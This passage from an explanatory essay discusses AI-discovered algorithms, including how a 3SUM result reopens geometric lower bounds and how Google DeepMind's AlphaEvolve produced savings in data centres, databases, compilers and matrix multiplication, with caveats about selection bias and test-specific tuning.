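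The result also reopens many geometric problems that, according to *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026), seemed stuck at n² only because of the assumption about 3SUM. For example, nobody now knows whether n² is the limit for finding three points on a line. Unlike a proven limit such as Kadane's, a limit that rests on repeated failure to do better may not be permanent.

### AI-discovered improvements in practical use

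In contrast to the 3SUM result, some AI-discovered algorithms have produced measurable savings without changing any theoretical bound. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve's discoveries were already in use across Google's data centres, hardware and software. One of them, a better rule for scheduling tasks, recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources, according to Google Cloud.

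Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists larger gains. A change to Google's Spanner database reduced the extra data it writes to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made models of molecular forces about four times faster to train and run. Compiler strategies from AlphaEvolve reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) reports that other AI methods made code 3 to 8% smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did. AI has so far brought useful gains to compilers, but these figures aren't evidence that the field is no longer slow.

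Google DeepMind describes its list as a selection of AlphaEvolve's most significant results, so the list has the same bias as PCAST's production-planning example. A doubling at one company is also weak evidence about the best existing methods, because outsiders can't tell how well the original program had been tuned. The search favors programs that score well on the chosen tests, so a program may do worse on other work. *AIChilles* (2026) introduces a tool for finding such weaknesses.

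AlphaEvolve's reported results on matrix multiplication include its failures. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it tried 54 matrix sizes, improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short of it for two. Its most celebrated result multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice, which is a saving of 2%. Using the new method repeatedly on matrices with 10,000 rows would save about 13%, going by the exponents alone.
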